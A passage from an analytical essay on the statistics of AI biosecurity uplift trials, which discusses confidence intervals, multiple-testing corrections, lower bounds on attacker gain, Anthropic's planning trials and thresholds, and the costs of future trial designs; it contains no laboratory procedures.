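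Even the 2.5 points depend on treating 55.3 percent as exact, but that is an estimate from 76 people, with a range of 44.1 to 65.9 percent by the same method. The published interval for the difference between the groups, which allows for chance in both, runs from −1.8 to +28.1 points. Because that interval includes zero, the trial does not establish a gain in cell culture at the usual 95 percent standard, even for people like the participants.

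Step 3 depends on why the reader is looking at cell culture. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task represents a distinct skill. That is reasonable for a reader who cared about cell culture from the start, but not for one who looks through five tasks and quotes the largest gain. The p-value for cell culture was 0.059, meaning that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur 5.9 percent of the time. If AI had no effect on any of the five tasks and their results were independent, the lowest of the five p-values would be 0.059 or less about 26 percent of the time.

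A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tasks. With five tasks, each 95 percent interval becomes a 99 percent interval, and the lower limit for the assisted group's success rate falls to 54.2 percent, slightly below the comparison group's observed rate.

| Attacker's unaided success | Bound from the observed rate, in points | Bound from the lower limit | Bound from the lower limit, corrected for five tasks |
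|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.8 | 47.8 | 44.2 |
| 30% | 38.8 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| 55.3% | 13.6 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| 68.8% | 0 | −11.0 | −14.6 |
| 80% | −11.2 | −22.2 | −25.8 |

Among participants who met the attendance standard, the p-value was 0.025, but the decision to quote that figure was also made after seeing the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI does, because the results of early studies in a young field can be analysed in so many ways. Neither p-value is close to meeting that threshold.

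Picking the best result can also exaggerate what a model does by itself. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reports an average score of 0.45 on a set of unusual biology questions. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raises the score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not check which of the 30 answers was right. An attacker who could check would get more from the model, so the choice of score belongs in step 1, with the description of the attacker.

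Estimating unaided success is the hardest step, and people who know the field can get it badly wrong. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 58.5 percent of the comparison group would succeed at molecular cloning, but only 18.4 percent did. For the three core tasks together, they assumed 18.8 percent and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 percent, but the actual figure was 6.6 percent. Overestimating unaided success is the safer mistake for a lower bound because it makes the bound too small, so step 4 uses the top of the range.

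For cell culture, there is at least some evidence. The two projections in the discussion of results over time put the comparison group's success rate at 63.5 or 80 percent after another eight weeks, both above 57.8 percent. If either is roughly right, the trial does not guarantee any uplift in cell culture for a novice who practises for 16 weeks in a similar laboratory.

The last step can follow the template in *Principles and Guidelines*. A trial's conclusion should name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the alternative and the study period, and should say that anything beyond these needs more evidence. A claim about attackers needs two more conditions. For cell culture, the claim could be that if novices with an equipped laboratory do at least as well with these models as the participants did, and would succeed no more than half the time without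 them, the models add at least 7.8 percentage points to their chance of success. More than half of the comparison group succeeded in eight weeks, so few readers should accept the second condition for a persistent attacker.

### What a null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues estimated a pooled 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the statistical model and its starting assumptions, the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying in that interval. The lower end is below 1, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter. The researchers put the probability that AI helped at 85.5 percent, which is a good reason to expect some gain but does not establish a minimum gain.

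The upper end makes an improvement of more than 2.6-fold unlikely for novices in this setting with the models of mid-2025, and the researchers offer it as a baseline for policy discussions. But it does not limit how much attackers could gain. In virus production, for example, 18.2 percent of the AI group succeeded. An attacker who had the same success rate with AI but only a 2 percent rate without it would improve ninefold. The researchers also caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk."

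Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have 90 percent power if AI raised success at the three core tasks from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, but so few people succeeded that the real power was much lower. They calculate that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from the comparison group's 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and tripling them would raise it to about 17 percent. So the trial would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

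Once the results are in, the interval is a better guide than the power. For the three core tasks together, it runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so a gain of 10 points is unlikely for people like the participants, but a gain of 5 remains possible. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests an equivalence test for researchers who want to claim that an effect is negligible. They decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. The core-task result would pass with a limit of 10 points in either direction but fail with a limit of 5. The cell-culture result would fail even with a limit of 25.

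A null result can still support a positive lower bound on how much AI helps an attacker. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 4 completed all three core tasks, and the lower limit for that success rate is 2 percent. If an attacker would certainly fail without AI but do as well as the participants with it, AI adds at least 2 percentage points to that attacker's chance of success. Such an attacker is hard to imagine, since 5 people in the comparison group succeeded without AI. The bound is positive despite the trial's finding of "no significant difference" because it compares the AI group with this attacker working without AI, not with the trial's comparison group.

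A lower bound near zero also doesn't show that the true gain is small. If an attacker would succeed at cell culture 68.8 percent of the time unaided, the lower bound on their gain, based on the observed rate, is zero. They could still gain up to 31.2 percentage points, which would bring their success rate to 100 percent. Showing that the true gain is small would require an upper limit on how well attackers could do with the model.

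*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) came close to this mistake. It reviewed four early studies of language models, including the RAND and OpenAI trials, and concluded that access to information through the models of the time "does not meaningfully increase" the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. Its main evidence was that the studies with an internet-only group had found no significant uplift. But RAND's trial could detect only changes of about one point or more on its nine-point scale. Another of the studies, an Anthropic test of Claude 3, reported "minor uplift", and the paper's table lists the statistical significance of that result as unclear.

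Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples. Their better argument, which does not depend on statistical significance, is that a written plan is an early step and an attacker still needs materials, skills and a laboratory. That gives reason to doubt how much a better plan would matter, but the trials themselves supported only the weaker conclusion that nobody had yet demonstrated a gain. Reflection's more recent claim that neither of two models offers material uplift is based on 20 people, and it should likewise say only that no material uplift was demonstrated.

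### Anthropic's planning trials

Developers have to make decisions based on results like these. The best-known example is Anthropic's trials of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, because the company discussed them when it introduced stricter safeguards in 2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that each group had 8 to 10 participants. They came from Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply contractors for AI work, so they may have been more used to language models than most people. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

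*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but with groups this small, the lower end of the interval for each could be far below those figures. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people without AI averaged 20 points out of 100, ten people with Opus 4 averaged 50.6, and scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 20. The ratio would be 2.53, but a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about 1.2 to 5.2. If a third group of ten averaged 34 points with Sonnet 4, a ratio of 1.70, the 16.6-point difference between the two models would not be statistically significant.

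A ratio of scores also depends on how the graders award points. If the rubric in this example gave everyone ten extra points for something easy, the averages would be 30 and 60.6 and the ratio would fall to 2.02, although the plans and the 30.6-point difference between the averages would be unchanged. A score is also not a probability of success, so doubling a plan's score might barely change its chance of working if the plan still contained one fatal error. Anthropic's count of critical failures may better indicate whether a plan would work.

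For the invented scores, the procedure gives a modest lower bound. By the observed average, someone who could write a 40-point plan after a month in a library would gain at least 10.6 points, making their score at least 1.27 times as high. An attacker who could write a 55-point plan alone would have no guaranteed gain.

However, the company's decision did not rest on a guaranteed gain. According to Ho and Berg, the threshold for the stricter protections covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic applies the protections when it cannot rule out that a model meets this threshold, so it needs an upper limit on attacker uplift before it can release a model without them. A trial with volunteers doesn't provide that limit unless attackers gain no more than volunteers do.

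The assumption therefore matters most for the models a company clears. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had so far applied the protection only to the Opus 4 family, which left out Sonnet 4. Other tests contributed to that judgement, including a long virology task on which Anthropic believed Sonnet 4 remained below the score that would count as a sign of danger. But if the planning trial also helped to clear Sonnet 4, someone had to treat a ratio of 1.70 as roughly the most an attacker would gain. That should trouble anyone who believes trial uplift is a minimum for attackers.

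Some of Anthropic's other thresholds aren't based on uplift. One test in the Opus 4 system card has 33 questions about biological weapons and uses the model's answers as a stand-in for those of an "uplifted novice". The threshold was to match or beat experts on more than 80 percent of the questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17 of the 33, although Anthropic considers the human grading unreliable. The test measures assisted success and leaves out what a novice could find without AI. That suits a company worried about how capable novices could become, but to learn how much of that capability comes from the model, Anthropic would also need to know how novices do alone.

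McCaslin and colleagues comment that a trial like Anthropic's can provide much valuable information, but that its value may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinise the method. Under their reporting standard, developers should say which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they settled this in advance. In a made-up example from the standard, a model's risk level rises if at least three of five warning signs are present, one of which is a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points". Such a rule should also specify whether the observed gain has to reach 30 points or the whole interval has to lie above 30. With small groups, requiring the whole interval to lie above 30 would almost never raise an alarm, while requiring only the observed gain to reach 30 would often raise one by chance when the true gain was somewhat smaller.

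Anthropic's 2026 system cards rely on somewhat different evidence. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the trial with doctoral-level biologists, who know far more than the people covered by Anthropic's 2025 threshold. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that card, the company concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1, the first of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but had not crossed CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The company applied safeguards, the summary says. "Probably crossed" is again a precautionary standard, which lets the company act without claiming to know the smallest gain to an attacker.

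Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, begins its summary of risk evaluations by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed and released. Comparisons between models are much cheaper than uplift trials and quick enough for frequent releases. But if they replaced trials, a mistake about how much the first model helps attackers would carry over to every later model that the company judged to be no more capable. A model that is no better overall could still be better at the task an attacker cares about.

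### Trials that could test the bound

The most direct test is the four-group trial mentioned earlier, which randomises both AI access and either hours or bonuses. The key result is the interaction, which is the gap between the AI and no-AI groups at high effort minus the same gap at low effort. It is positive if AI complements effort over that range and negative if AI substitutes for effort.

Interactions are expensive to measure. Let N be the total number of participants and σ² the variance of the outcome, assumed to be the same in every group. An ordinary trial has N/2 people in each of two groups, so the variance of the estimated gap is

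σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

The four-group trial has N/4 people in each group, and the interaction combines chance variation from all four averages:

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

The interaction estimate has four times the variance of the gap estimate, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the gap takes 4N people. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the same factor as a rule of thumb. 4N people are enough only if the interaction is as large as the gap. Detecting an interaction half that size requires an estimate twice as precise, which takes four times as many people again, or 16N.

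For example, if AI adds 30 points at low effort and 10 at high effort, the average gap is 20 points and the interaction (the change in the gap from low to high effort) is −20. If AI adds 25 and 15 points instead, the average gap is still 20 but the interaction is only −10. An ordinary trial needs about 120 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 percent. Detecting the interaction would take roughly 480 people in the first case and 1,920 in the second. At the laboratory trial's cost per participant, that is about $6 million and $24 million, excluding pay for longer hours. The stricter significance threshold of 0.005 would add about 70 percent to each number.

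Researchers could test the bound without measuring the interaction by adding a third group to an ordinary trial, with no AI but twice the time. That group's success rate would estimate how often a more persistent attacker would succeed without AI. Subtracting it from the AI group's success rate would give the one-assumption bound for that attacker. Because this compares only two groups, it needs only 50% more people than the original trial.

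The third group, which works without AI for 312 hours, would give a different bound in each of the two invented cases. If AI doubles people's speed, this group would do as well as the AI group does in 156 hours, so the bound would be zero. If AI instead raises the share of people who can ever finish, 9.7 percent of the AI group would finish in 156 hours and 5.4 percent of the third group in 312, so the bound would be 4.3 percentage points. A positive bound at 312 hours could also come from a speed-up of more than twofold. Whatever the mechanism, the bound would hold for attackers who resemble the participants and work for 312 hours.

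Hours are easier to control than motivation. Researchers can close the laboratory after a fixed time, but a bonus may not make people try harder, so researchers would need to check that it did. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends logging active and idle time, questions to the AI and revisions, and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. The adjustment needs care because AI changes how long people work. Among participants who worked 100 hours, those with AI may have stopped because they thought they were done, and those without it because they gave up. Comparing them would not show the effect of AI at equal effort. Researchers can avoid that problem by assigning the hours at random.

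Researchers could also extend a trial until the completion curves flatten, without keeping every participant. When the laboratory trial ended, 24 people in the comparison group and 13 in the AI group had met the attendance standard without succeeding at cell culture. Continuing with only those 37 would have cost much less than extending the trial for everybody. Under the two earlier projections, either about 13 or about 4 of the 24 in the comparison group would have succeeded in another eight weeks. A result near 13 would mean that the comparison group was still catching up, while a result near 4 would mean that most of the people who could succeed without AI had already done so. Researchers would have to plan the extension before the trial began and pay participants enough that those who stayed were not just the most determined.

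With long follow-up, the models usually go out of date before the results arrive, but this matters less for the group without AI. Researchers could measure once, over a year or more, how often novices succeed at a standard task with only the internet, then compare that rate with the AI group's in each new trial that used the same task, laboratory and recruitment. They would lose some of the protection of randomisation because the groups would have started in different years. But the unaided success rate is the figure most needed to establish the bound, and researchers would not have to measure it again for every model.
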